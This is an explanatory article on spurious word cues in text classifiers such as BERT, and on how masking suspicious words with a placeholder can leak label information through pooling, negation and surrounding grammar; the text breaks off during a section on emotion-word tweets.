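# How masking suspicious words in training text can create new cues for classifiers

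## Unreliable word cues in text classifiers and the idea of masking them

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of categories, such as spam or not spam, hateful or harmless, or supported or refuted by the evidence. Developers train one by collecting examples, attaching the correct category (the label) to each, and adjusting the program until its output matches the labels. Some words will appear more often with one label for reasons that have little to do with the task, which might include the writers' habits or where the examples were gathered. Such a word is a spurious cue, a feature of the text that is associated with a label in the training data but isn't a reliable reason for it. Researchers call a spurious cue an artifact when it comes from how people collected, wrote or edited the dataset.

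Masking replaces each suspicious word in the training text with a placeholder, written [MASK] here, so that the classifier cannot learn from the word. However, the placeholder, its position and the grammar around it can also correlate with the label, so masking may replace one cue with another.

### How a classifier learns from labelled text

Most experiments on this subject used BERT, a language model from Google, or close relatives of it. BERT's base version has 110 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, which is tiny by 2026 standards. As Devlin, Chang and colleagues describe in *BERT* (2018), the software first cuts a text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Twelve layers of the network then recompute each vector using all the others, on both its left and its right.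 Every input starts with an extra symbol, whose final vector, C, serves as a summary of the whole text.

To classify text, the developer adds a single new layer, a table of weights W with one row per label. The probabilities of the labels are softmax(CWᵀ), where softmax turns raw scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label. Training adjusts all the numbers in the network, old and new, to reduce the loss. Most of these numbers come from BERT's pretraining on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. Continuing the training on labelled examples is called fine-tuning, and it takes only about an hour on one specialised chip.

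BERT's [MASK] symbol comes from its pretraining. The software picks 15% of the tokens in a text at random, replaces 80% of those with [MASK] and 10% with a random token, and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged. The network learns to predict the original token at each of these positions from the words around it. Because the positions are random, a [MASK] in pretraining carries no information about what kind of text it is in. The symbol does not occur in ordinary fine-tuning, a mismatch that Devlin and colleagues considered a drawback and reduced with the 80/10/10 rule. Masking suspicious words brings the symbol back into fine-tuning, but at positions that are not random.

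### Three hypotheses for one premise

Much of what researchers know about artifacts comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise entails, contradicts or is neutral towards a hypothesis. For example, the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock" entails the hypothesis "There are at least three people on a loading dock" and contradicts "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." It is neutral towards "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family", which may well be true, but the premise doesn't include her motives.

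All four sentences come from SNLI, the Stanford NLI corpus. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes how about 2,500 crowd workers wrote its hypotheses. For each photo, a worker saw only the caption and wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The corpus has 570,152 sentence pairs. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced its successor, MultiNLI, which has 433,000 pairs collected in much the same way, but with premises from ten genres of speech and writing instead of photo captions. The training data and the "matched" test set cover five of these genres, and the "mismatched" test set covers the other five.

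Every worker wrote one hypothesis of each kind, so the three labels are about equally common and blind guessing gets about a third right. A classifier that doesn't see the premise should do no better. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, tested this by training fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that uses only single words and pairs of neighbouring words, on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, 53.9% of matched MultiNLI and 52.3% of mismatched MultiNLI. Always choosing the most common label gets 34% to 35% on these sets. A classifier given only part of the input is called a partial-input baseline. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, got a similar result by fine-tuning the small pretrained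 model ELECTRA-Small on SNLI. Its accuracy was 61.6% from the hypothesis alone and 89.4% with the premise included.

A caption's wording hints at its label because workers in a hurry reuse the same few tricks. To write a true caption, they made the original vaguer, changing a dog to an animal or a beach to "outdoors". To write one that might be true, they added a purpose or a reason, as with the woman providing for her family. To write a false one, they negated something or said that everybody was asleep. The instructions may have contributed. They included "There are animals outdoors" as a model answer for a caption about two dogs in a field, and "animal" and "outdoors" were later among the words most typical of entailment. Gururangan and colleagues think the example probably primed the workers.

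The word "nobody" is the starkest case. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) counted the SNLI training pairs that contain it anywhere and found that 2,368 are contradictions and 13 are not. *Investigating Biases in Textual Entailment Datasets* (2019) points out that when a caption describes a person doing something, a worker can write a false sentence just by replacing the person with "nobody". Still, the word occurs in fewer than one in 200 training pairs, so it cannot account for much of that 67%. Gururangan and colleagues note that even the most predictive words are not very frequent. The score comes from many small cues combined, which makes it hard to fix the data by masking a short list of words.

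Having language models write the hypotheses doesn't help much either. According to *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), the contradictions they write also contain negation words.

### Identity words in hate speech detection

Outside NLI, the cues often come from what people post online and where researchers collected it. Hate speech classifiers tend to treat the mere name of a group as a sign of hatred. Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, show a fine-tuned BERT classifier labelling the question "what have jews done to you?" as hateful. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020) reports that BERT flagged a New York Times sentence about ethnic hatred because of the word "black". Early classifiers for toxic comments on Wikipedia gave high toxicity scores to "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues, in *Measuring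 and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), traced such errors to imbalanced training data, in which comments with identity words were toxic far more often than comments in general.

Words that name no group can also become cues. In one widely used Twitter dataset, "football" and "announcer" happened to be associated with hate speech because of how the collectors had searched. Identity words are a harder problem. A caption writer could have avoided "nobody" without affecting the task, but hate speech, under the definition Ramponi and Tonelli use, targets a protected group or someone for belonging to one. A good classifier has to recognize that a post is about Muslims without treating that as evidence of hate speech, and masking the word removes some of the information needed to do this.

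### High scores at home, failures elsewhere

A spurious cue does no visible harm while the test data share it. Developers usually test on a held-back part of the same dataset, written by the same people with the same habits, so the shortcut works there too. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) observe in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that when a shallow rule often yields the correct output, the training loss does little to push a model to learn anything deeper.

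A classifier with access to the whole input may not rely on a cue that exists in the data. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. This gap suggests that the model relied on similar cues, though the second group could be harder for other reasons as well. Serrano and colleagues showed more directly that large pretrained models pick up these cues. They fine-tuned three copies of RoBERTa-large, a bigger relative of BERT, on SNLI and evaluated them on test examples containing words strongly tied to one label. The models did better when the label was the usual one for the word than when it was not, and the probability of a gap this large arising by chance was at most 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷.

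Researchers use out-of-distribution tests to see what happens when a shortcut stops working. These tests run the classifier on data collected or built differently from the training data. Three such tests appear often in this literature.

HANS, by McCoy and colleagues, contains NLI pairs such as the premise "The actor was paid by the judge" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", where every content word matches but the entailment fails. On pairs like this, BERT and three older models mostly scored under 10%, where chance is 50%. Symmetric FEVER, from *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019), pairs each factual claim once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it, so that no word in the claim can predict the answer. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% to 58.3% on this dataset. PAWS (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) contains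 pairs of sentences with nearly the same words, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", and a model must decide whether they mean the same thing. A BERT model trained on pairs of questions from Quora scored over 90% on that data but 33% on PAWS.

HANS and PAWS target word overlap and word order, not single give-away words. A classifier cured of "nobody" could still fail both.

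When classifiers rely on identity words, their errors are also unfair because they fall on the people hate speech rules are meant to protect. Ramponi and Tonelli trained BERT to detect hate speech using Twitter posts, then tested it on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. It wrongly flagged 40% of the harmless posts that mentioned a minority group.

### The proposal, and what it leaves behind

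There is a good case for masking, because a classifier cannot tie a label to a word that never occurs in its training data. Masking hides words without discarding examples, changing labels or modifying the model, and the developer decides exactly which words to hide. Deleting the words has the same advantages but leaves broken sentences. Ramponi and Tonelli replace every spurious identity word with one reserved symbol before fine-tuning. This symbol never occurs in the posts that the classifier later has to judge, so whatever the classifier has learned about it should not affect its predictions. They also expect the symbol to absorb the predictive weight of the hidden words, whereas deletion would shift that weight to neighbouring words.

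Their results support much of this. In the test on Stormfront, the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged fell from 40.2% to 11.6% with masking and to 21.7% with deletion. They trained on each of four platforms and tested on all four, and masking identity words gave fewer false alarms than deleting them in all sixteen combinations. But masking also lowered the F1 score, a measure that counts both missed hate and false alarms, from 67.7 to 63.1 in the Stormfront test. Masking spurious words that name no group gave mixed results.

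However, a lower rate of false alarms does not show what the classifier relies on instead. Gururangan and colleagues had already warned that this general kind of repair can backfire. Removing every contradiction that contains "no", for example, leaves the word mostly in entailments and neutral pairs, which is a new artifact. With masking, the words that remain can cause label leakage, in which information about the correct label reaches the model by an unintended route.

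In a constructed example, someone cleaning up SNLI flags "sleeping", one of the dataset's strongest cues for contradiction. The hypothesis "The man is not sleeping" contradicts the premise "A man naps on a bench" but is labeled an entailment of "A man is jogging". Masking turns the hypothesis into "The man is not [MASK]" in both pairs. This hides the word needed to tell the pairs apart but leaves "not", and negation is itself a cue for contradiction. In SNLI, 58.4% of the pairs with a negation are contradictions, according to *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019), compared with 33.3% expected by chance. The cue would be weaker in MultiNLI, where *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases* (2020) puts the figure for "not" at 45.3%. Both percentages describe unmasked text, so experiments would have to show how much a classifier trained on masked text relies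 on the remaining "not".

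## Deciding which words are suspicious

Masking starts with a list of words to hide. For SNLI, that list could begin with "nobody" and "sleeping", which hardly anyone would defend as reasons for a label. "Not" is harder to classify because it is a cue for contradiction but also reverses the meaning of a sentence. Some methods for finding candidates need only the training data, while others need a trained model. All of them find words that correlate with a label, but someone still has to decide whether a given word is a bad reason for that label.

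### Scores from word counts

The simplest score is pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how common a label is among texts containing a word with how common the label is overall:

PMI(w, y) = log( p(y | w) / p(y) )

Here p(y | w) is the share of texts with the word w that have the label y, and p(y) is the label's share of the whole dataset. A score of zero means that the word doesn't help predict the label. Each label makes up a third of SNLI, so a word that occurs only in contradictions scores log 3, or 1.10, for that label. But even a word that occurs only once in the dataset scores 1.10 for the label of the text it appears in. Gururangan and colleagues, who used PMI to find artifacts in SNLI, had to account for frequency separately.

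Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, replaced the arbitrary frequency cutoffs with a statistical test. Their z-score counts how many standard errors a word's share of one label lies above the share expected by chance:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

In this formula, n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have the label, and p₀ is the chance share, which is 1/3 for SNLI. The same formula works for pairs of words. According to Román Jaimes, "is sleeping" occurs 3,737 times in the SNLI training data, and 86% of those cases are contradictions. The calculation goes as follows:

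- p₀(1 − p₀) = 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.2222
- the standard error is √(0.2222 / 3,737) = 0.00771
- z = (0.86 − 0.3333) / 0.00771 = 68.3

A single word would have a z-score above 2.33 by chance about 1% of the time. SNLI has about 28,000 different words, so around 280 of them would pass that cutoff even if no word had a real connection to a label. Gardner and colleagues therefore use a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 1% by the number of words tested and raises the cutoff to about 4.96. There are more word pairs than words, so a test of pairs needs a somewhat higher cutoff, but a z-score of 68.3 would pass any reasonable cutoff.

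Román Jaimes started from another score, local mutual information (LMI), which multiplies PMI by the number of times the word occurs with the label. This gives very common words too much weight, so the log-frequency version (LF-LMI) uses the logarithm of that number instead:

LF-LMI(w, y) = log(count(w, y)) × log( p(y | w) / p(y) )

The table compares the four scores for contradiction. Where Román Jaimes does not report a score, the table gives one calculated from the rounded counts. The last row is a constructed example.

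| Phrase | Occurrences | Share in contradictions | PMI | z-score | LMI | LF-LMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "nobody is" | 1,784 | 100% | 1.10 | 60 | 1,962 | 8.26 |
| "is sleeping" | 3,737 | 86% | 0.95 | 68 | 3,097 | 7.75 |
| "in the" | 33,127 | 42% | 0.23 | 33 | 3,269 | 2.2 |
| a word seen once | 1 | 100% | 1.10 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0 |

LMI ranks "in the" first for contradiction, although most sentences containing it have another label. With LF-LMI, at least 83% of the sentences containing each of the top fifteen pairs are labeled contradiction, and five of the pairs contain a negation, compared with one under plain LMI. LF-LMI is therefore a better source for a short list of words to mask, but it has no cutoff for significance. Román Jaimes took the top 20 pairs for each label and had a language model rewrite examples that contained them.

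The z-score has a cutoff, but it flags far too many words and phrases. "In the" easily exceeds the cutoff, and "for" and "to" have the highest z-scores for the neutral label. These correlations are real, since neutral hypotheses often give a purpose, but masking every "to" and "for" in a dataset would make its sentences unreadable.

The list of suspicious words also grows with the dataset. Gardner and colleagues model a biased writer as someone who drafts examples and discards a fraction r of those in which a certain word appears with one of two labels. The other label's share of the remaining examples containing that word then approaches 1/(2 − r) instead of one half. With r = 0.1, that share is 52.6%. Collecting more examples from the same writer doesn't bring it back to 50%, but does make the deviation easier to detect. In a large enough dataset, even a tiny bias becomes statistically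 significant, so a high z-score is good evidence that a correlation exists, even if it is too weak to matter.

### Scores from a trained model

Attribution scores estimate how much each word contributes to a classifier's prediction. In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) computed these scores from BERT's attention, the weights with which a layer mixes the tokens' vectors. For each word in a review, they multiplied its weight in the final summary vector by the probability of the predicted label, adding a minus sign if the prediction was negative. They averaged the results over all reviews, rescaled them and took the logarithm. They then subtracted λ / log(1 + c), where c is the word's frequency and λ is a constant, to keep rare words from ranking highly by chance.

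The top of such a list includes good reasons for a classification as well as bad ones. For film reviews, it began with "terrific" and "impeccable". Wang and colleagues therefore ran the same model on a second dataset, rescaled both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted one from the other. "Great" should be important in reviews of any kind, whereas "Spielberg" matters only for films. But this comparison can also make "delicious" look suspicious, because it matters only for food, even though it is a good reason to call a restaurant review positive.

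To catch words like "delicious", a third step replaced each suspicious word with synonyms and measured how much the model's accuracy changed. If the word is a good reason for the label, a synonym should work about as well. In one review of a kitchen product, changing "bread" to "loaf" flipped the prediction from negative to positive.

Three crowd workers then judged whether each flagged word determined the sentiment of its sentences. The table gives the share of the top 50 words that the workers confirmed as spurious.

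| Reviews | Attention only | With a second dataset | With synonyms too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films (SST-2) | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Restaurants (Yelp) | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Kitchen products (Amazon) | 78% | 100% | 100% |

Even after all three steps, about two thirds of the words flagged in film reviews were flagged wrongly. The kitchen list did well because it consisted largely of brand names and utensils. Replacing attention with integrated gradients, another attribution method, made little difference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attribution scores may not reflect how a model works.

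Another weakness of comparing datasets is that it can only expose a cue that is missing or unimportant in one of them. This matters a lot for NLI because negation is associated with contradiction in both SNLI and MultiNLI. Comparing the two would therefore tend to make "not" look like a good reason to predict contradiction.

Wang and colleagues then masked the words that the crowd workers had confirmed. A classifier trained on kitchen reviews improved from 71.5% to 72.8% on film reviews, while one trained on film reviews fell from 84.3% to 84.1% on electronics. They also tried masking with a classifier that used biographies to distinguish surgeons from other physicians, in data where most surgeons were men. Masking in training narrowed the accuracy gap between men and women from 5.5 to 0.9 points, mostly because accuracy for women fell from 99.5% to 92.4%.

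### The dispute over "amazing"

The crowd workers had to judge whether a word determines the sentiment, which assumes that some words do. Gardner and colleagues reject this assumption for tasks meant to test language understanding. They argue that these tasks should be competency problems, in which no single feature, such as the presence of a word, carries any information about the label. Formally, p(y | xᵢ) is the same for every label y, whatever the feature xᵢ. They therefore consider any correlation between a single word and a label in these tasks spurious.

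Their example is "amazing" in film reviews. The word usually appears in positive reviews, but it can also appear in negated or sarcastic sentences, so a competent reader would not judge sentiment from that word alone. On this view, the correlation reflects how often reviewers use the word sincerely, not a rule of English.

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, had drawn the line elsewhere. They call a word genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect it to help determine the label. "Wonderful" is genuine and "Spielberg" is spurious, even though both go with good reviews. To tell such words apart automatically, they match each sentence s containing a word w with the most similar context s* around a different word, then average the difference between the labels, which are +1 or −1:

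τ = (1/N) Σ (y_s − y_s*)

For example, "it's refreshing to see a movie that" comes from a positive review, and its closest match, "it's rare to see a movie that", comes from a negative one. This pair adds 1 − (−1) = 2 to the sum for "refreshing". A positive sentence with "under the direction of spielberg" matches another positive sentence with "under the direction of kevin", so that pair adds 0 to the sum for "spielberg".

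Good matches are often hard to find, so Wang and Culotta combined τ with measures of match quality and trained a small classifier on a few hundred words that people had labelled as spurious or genuine. Given one spurious and one genuine word, it ranked them correctly between 66% and 82% of the time, depending on the dataset. This is accurate enough to help sort candidates, but not to mask words without a human check. They also removed the suspected words from a simple word-count classifier, which helped on sentences where the cues were misleading and hurt on sentences where they suggested the correct label. Overall performance fell because the second group was larger.

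Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied to Gardner and colleagues with the example "the pizza was amazing". Suppose reviewers like pizza, so that "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with positive reviews. We can easily imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but not reviewers who use "amazing" as a complaint. Changing "pizza" to "movie" doesn't change the label, whereas changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. Eisenstein worries most about correlations where changing the word would not change the label, because they often fail on data from other sources.

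Eisenstein also shows that real text could rarely meet the standard of a competency problem. In his toy grammar, each review consists of a subject, a verb phrase such as "is" or "isn't", and an adjective. For neither the verb phrase nor the adjective to carry information about the label, reviewers would have to use "isn't" exactly half the time in both positive and negative reviews, which real reviewers don't do. He concludes that a word must correlate with the label to be spurious in the causal sense, but that correlation is not sufficient, and only knowledge of the task can settle whether the word is spurious.

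A simple division into spurious and genuine words is also too coarse for "not". *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) describes words by two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the word with another fitting word would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to a text with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name scores low on both, so a model should ignore it. "Not" has a high probability of necessity and a low probability of sufficiency, so a model needs to take the word into account but should never predict contradiction from it alone.

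Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with the premise that a differential "compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow", which contradicts it. Masking "not" leaves "The differential will ____ grow", and no reader could determine the label. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) similarly argues that too much balancing of the labels for each word throws away meaningful signal.

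The two sides disagree less about masking than they seem to. Gardner and colleagues want to measure whether a machine understands language, and they grant that relying on "amazing" is useful if the goal is to classify reviews accurately. Their definition counts every correlated word as spurious, so it cannot be used to choose which words to mask. A much more useful test for that purpose is to swap the word and see whether the correct label changes. By that test, "Spielberg" can be masked, but "amazing" and "not" should be kept.

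### Whether the model uses the cue

A cue in the data does no harm if the trained model ignores it. Gardner and colleagues tested whether a model ignores such cues by giving single-word inputs to an SNLI-trained ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-scores with the 50 lowest. The model's average probability for the label was higher for the high-scoring words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. The model had clearly absorbed the correlations in some form. But Gardner and colleagues admit that one-word inputs are very unnatural, and an average over 50 words is weak evidence about any one of them.

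*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) tests cues one by one in full sentences. First, GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, reads 5,000 MultiNLI training examples in small batches, without their labels. It proposes surface patterns, each with a line of code that checks whether a text contains the pattern. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code. Removing faulty patterns and duplicates left 172 of the original 625.

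They then split the examples in two and tested each pattern on the larger part, correcting for the number of tests. A pattern needed an odds ratio of at least 1.5, meaning that the odds of the label were at least 1.5 times as high with the pattern as without it. It then had to pass again on the held-out part. Ten patterns made the final list, including several versions of word overlap between premise and hypothesis, which is associated with entailment, and negation in the hypothesis, which is associated with contradiction.

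The last stage tests the trained model with counterfactual edits. GPT-4o rewrites an example to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. In one case, "because no one knows this construction style" became "because this construction style is unknown". Code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the rewritten example without seeing the original label. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the model uses a pattern if removing it lowers the model's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

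By this standard, BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six, with the same result in all three training runs of each model. Removing word overlap lowered the probability of entailment by 11 to 15 points, and removing negation lowered the probability of contradiction by about 8 points. Three patterns affected BERT but not RoBERTa, including one that combines "there", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise with "no" or "none" in the hypothesis. Both models had the same training data and were tested on the same edits, which is good evidence that a cue in the data can affect one model and not another.

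The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, failed the test for both models. It combines a word such as "always" or "every" in the premise with one such as "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. Ravuru and Srivastava take the failure as proof that models don't necessarily use a strongly correlated pattern, but the result is weak because it rests on only 27 edited pairs. By their own estimate, the test had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of the size they saw. The average drop was 7.4 points, nearly as large as for negation, which passed with 421 pairs, so the models may well use this pattern too.

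Ravuru and Srivastava note that every edit also changes properties of the text other than its target. Patterns often occur together and GPT-4o removes them together, so the measured drop is an upper limit on each one's contribution. A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted NLI edits and found that 45 kept the correct label. Some of the rest softened the original, for example from "never" to "rarely", which could itself lower the probability of contradiction. The pipeline also misses any cue that a line of code cannot express, such as topic or style.

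### When the flag is wrong

Ravuru and Srivastava ran the same pipeline on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB. It flagged ten patterns in each, nearly all of them lists of words such as "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful". That list has an odds ratio of 5.26, well above the 2.86 for negation in MultiNLI. BERT used none of the patterns common enough to test, which numbered five in SST-2 and eight in IMDB. The average change in probability was under one point. They ran this test on only one trained model per dataset.

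The edits had to keep the review positive, so other words still expressed the praise. The result therefore suggests that BERT responds to the praise without depending on the word "excellent", as a good classifier should, and not that it ignores the word. Someone who went by the odds ratio alone would still mask words like this. In a constructed example, "The acting is excellent" and "The acting is dreadful" would both become "The acting is [MASK]", with opposite labels and nothing left in the sentence to justify either.

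A model can also rely on a word for good reason. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, both BERT and RoBERTa used all ten flagged patterns. Six of these contain names of religious, ethnic or other groups, which are familiar spurious cues. But removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, lowering BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 67 points, and insults are a large part of what makes a comment toxic. The counterfactual test can show that a model uses a pattern, but a person still has to judge whether the model should use it.

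The same problem arises in data for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. Ravuru and Srivastava applied the discovery and statistical stages to RewardBench 2, a collection of prompts with preferred and rejected answers, without testing any model. In the safety questions, a refusal phrase in reply to a prompt about personal information had an odds ratio of 161 for being in the preferred answer, but refusing may be the right response to many of these prompts. In the maths questions, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" had an odds ratio of 22.7, and it is much harder to see why that phrase would make an answer better. Other patterns involved length and layout, which masking individual words would leave largely intact. In the subset called Focus, answers with more than 300 words and answers with more than three bullet points were both more likely to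 be rejected.

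## How a masked word can still reveal the label

Once someone has settled on a list of suspicious words, masking them is easy. A program replaces every listed word in the training texts with [MASK], without looking at the labels. This can still create a new cue, because if the listed words appear more often in texts with one label, [MASK] will too.

By the data processing inequality, no operation on data can increase the information it carries about something else, so a masked text never contains more information about the label than the original did. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) explains that processing can make data easier to compute with, but can't "create information out of thin air". If the mask is still a new artifact, it must be new in a sense other than adding information.

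### The same information in an easier form

The inequality assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Such a reader can decrypt any encrypted message and so learns as much from it as from the original, while the encrypted message is close to useless to everyone else. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) therefore counts only the information that a given kind of model can extract. By this measure, computation can create usable information, for example by decrypting the message. *Data Checklist* (2024) applies the same measure to datasets and notes that a transformed input often has more usable information than the original, although the transformation adds no information in the strict sense. Masking can likewise make a hard-to-learn cue easier for a classifier to use.

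It helps to split the information in a masked text into two parts. Let Y be the label, X′ the masked text and M the mask pattern, meaning whether, where and how often masks occur, without the remaining words. Then:

I(Y; X′) = I(Y; M) + I(Y; X′ | M)

The left side is the mutual information between label and text, which is how much reading the text reduces uncertainty about the label on average. With three equally common labels, the uncertainty before reading is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. The term I(Y; M) is how much someone could learn about the label from the mask pattern alone. The term I(Y; X′ | M) is how much the remaining words add once the mask positions are known.

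The equation is the chain rule of information theory with one simplification. The chain rule gives the information in the masked text and the mask pattern together, but the masked text already shows where the masks are, so the pattern adds no information.

That simplification only works because [MASK] is a reserved symbol that never occurs as an ordinary word. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, derived the general version for images with some of their pixels removed:

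I(C; x′) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

Here C is the class of the image, x′ is the edited image, and the subtracted term is called the mitigator. If every missing pixel has a reserved value, the edited image shows exactly where the gaps are, so the mitigator is zero and nothing is subtracted from the mask information. If the filling blends in so well that nobody can find it, the mitigator roughly cancels the mask information, which is the theoretical argument for infilling.

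In one example, a model must decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. Blacking out the object removes all its pixels, but the position of the black patch still reveals the answer. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, classifiers reached almost 80% accuracy from the shapes of the masks alone, compared with 85% from the full images. These masks covered the pixels that mattered most to a trained classifier, so they followed the content of each photo closely. A fixed word list is much cruder, so the 80% figure shouldn't be taken as an estimate for text.

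Researchers still correct for this leakage when they evaluate attribution scores for image classifiers, as in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026). *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) avoids it by choosing masks without regard to the image or its class, so the masks can't carry class information. Someone who wants to hide particular words can't use this method, because the masks have to go where those words are.

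### Ten weak cues become one strong one

Consider a constructed dataset in which the three NLI labels are equally common. Each of ten flagged words occurs in 10 contradictions, 4 entailments and 4 neutral hypotheses. The share of contradictions is 55.6% for each word, but with only 18 occurrences its z-score is just 2.0, far below the cutoff of 4.96 that Gardner and colleagues used for SNLI. Masking replaces all ten words with one symbol, which then occurs in 100 contradictions, 40 entailments and 40 neutral hypotheses:

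z = (0.5556 − 0.3333) / √(0.2222 / 180) = 6.3

The share of contradictions is still 55.6%. The z-score is higher only because there are ten times as many occurrences, and it grows with the square root of that number. A classifier probably benefits similarly, since it can learn about one symbol from 180 examples instead of ten words from 18 examples each. The presence of the pooled cue doesn't show that a particular classifier uses it, as Ravuru and Srivastava found for other patterns.

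The benefit should be smaller for words with similar meanings. BERT already represents "asleep" and "sleeping" by similar vectors, so what it learns about one carries over to the other even without masking. Pooling should matter most for words that have little in common except their label.

Pooling can also cancel cues out. Suppose the list contains ten more words that lean towards entailment in the same proportions and ten that lean towards neutral. The mask then occurs 180 times with each label, so its presence carries no information about the label. But many real lists lean towards one label. For example, the words in a list of identity words from hate speech data are all associated with the hateful label.

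Another problem arises if someone picked the ten words because of their counts. A word that occurs 18 times and has no connection to any label still has about a 4.3% chance of appearing in 10 or more contradictions. Among 230 such words, around ten will do so by chance. Masking those ten combines their chance associations into a cue that looks very strong in the training data but is useless everywhere else. The program that applies the list never reads a label, but the labels determined which words went on the list, so the data processing inequality applies only to new texts. A strict significance cutoff helps by keeping most words that qualify by chance off the list.

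Something like pooling seems to have happened by accident in the hate speech data that Ramponi and Tonelli used. The posts have [user] in place of usernames to protect people's privacy. On Twitter, this placeholder ranked fifth among the tokens most closely associated with hate, one place above "idiot". Few usernames would have occurred often enough on their own to rank so high. Their BERT classifier also flagged the harmless post "RT [user]: I'm mad at this", which contains both [user] and "RT", another of the top ten tokens.

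### Negation and tense around the gap

A mask can be part of a cue even when its presence alone carries no information about the label. In another constructed dataset, masks occur in 100 hypotheses of each label. The table shows which words come before the masks.

| Pattern | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not [MASK]" | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| "will [MASK]" | 5 | 5 | 40 |
| other masks | 55 | 90 | 55 |
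| all masks | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Hypotheses containing "not [MASK]" are labelled contradiction in 80% of cases, with a z-score of 7.0. "Will [MASK]" predicts neutral equally well. That would make sense in a dataset of photo captions, because a worker asked for a statement that might be true could describe a later event, which the photo can't show. Hypotheses with neither word before the mask still lean towards entailment, at 45%. Among the masked hypotheses, these patterns provide about 0.25 of the 1.58 bits needed to determine the label. If the masks' positions are also uninformative, all of this information is in the term I(Y; X′ | M), and a check that only compares how often masks occur with each label would miss it.

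The words "not" and "will" were in these sentences before masking and may already have been cues, but masking changes the context in which the classifier learns about them. In the original text, "not" might have come before 25 different verbs, twice each, and the classifier could have learned that the verb matters. After masking, "not" and the mask token appear together 50 times, without the verb that could have shown when "not" leads to a contradiction. This is an inference from how training works, and direct measurements of negation and tense next to a mask are scarce.

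Grammar also reveals the form of a missing word. "Slept" fits "has [MASK]", "sleep" fits "will [MASK]" and "sleeping" fits "is [MASK]". If the flagged words for one label are mostly verbs and those for another are mostly nouns, a classifier can tell the two groups apart from the neighbouring words alone.

A pretrained model may be able to recover the masked word from its context. BERT learns to predict the word behind [MASK] during pretraining, and the context in "A man is [MASK] in bed with his eyes closed" strongly suggests "sleeping". The vector at the masked position would then contain much of the information that "sleeping" used to provide, and fine-tuning could restore the cue by connecting that vector to the contradiction label. A newly reserved symbol is not used in pretraining, but a model can still learn from "in bed" and "eyes closed", which are proxies for the hidden word.

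### The "unhappy" tweets

A 2018 competition, described in *IEST* (Klinger, De Clercq and colleagues, 2018), measured how much the text around a placeholder can reveal. The organisers collected tweets in which an emotion word such as "happy", "afraid" or "furious" came directly before "that", "when" or "because". They replaced the word with a placeholder and asked teams to predict which of six emotions it expressed. There were 153,383 tweets for training and 28,757 for testing. Every tweet was supposed to contain a placeholder, so its presence was no help and the systems had to rely on the surrounding words.

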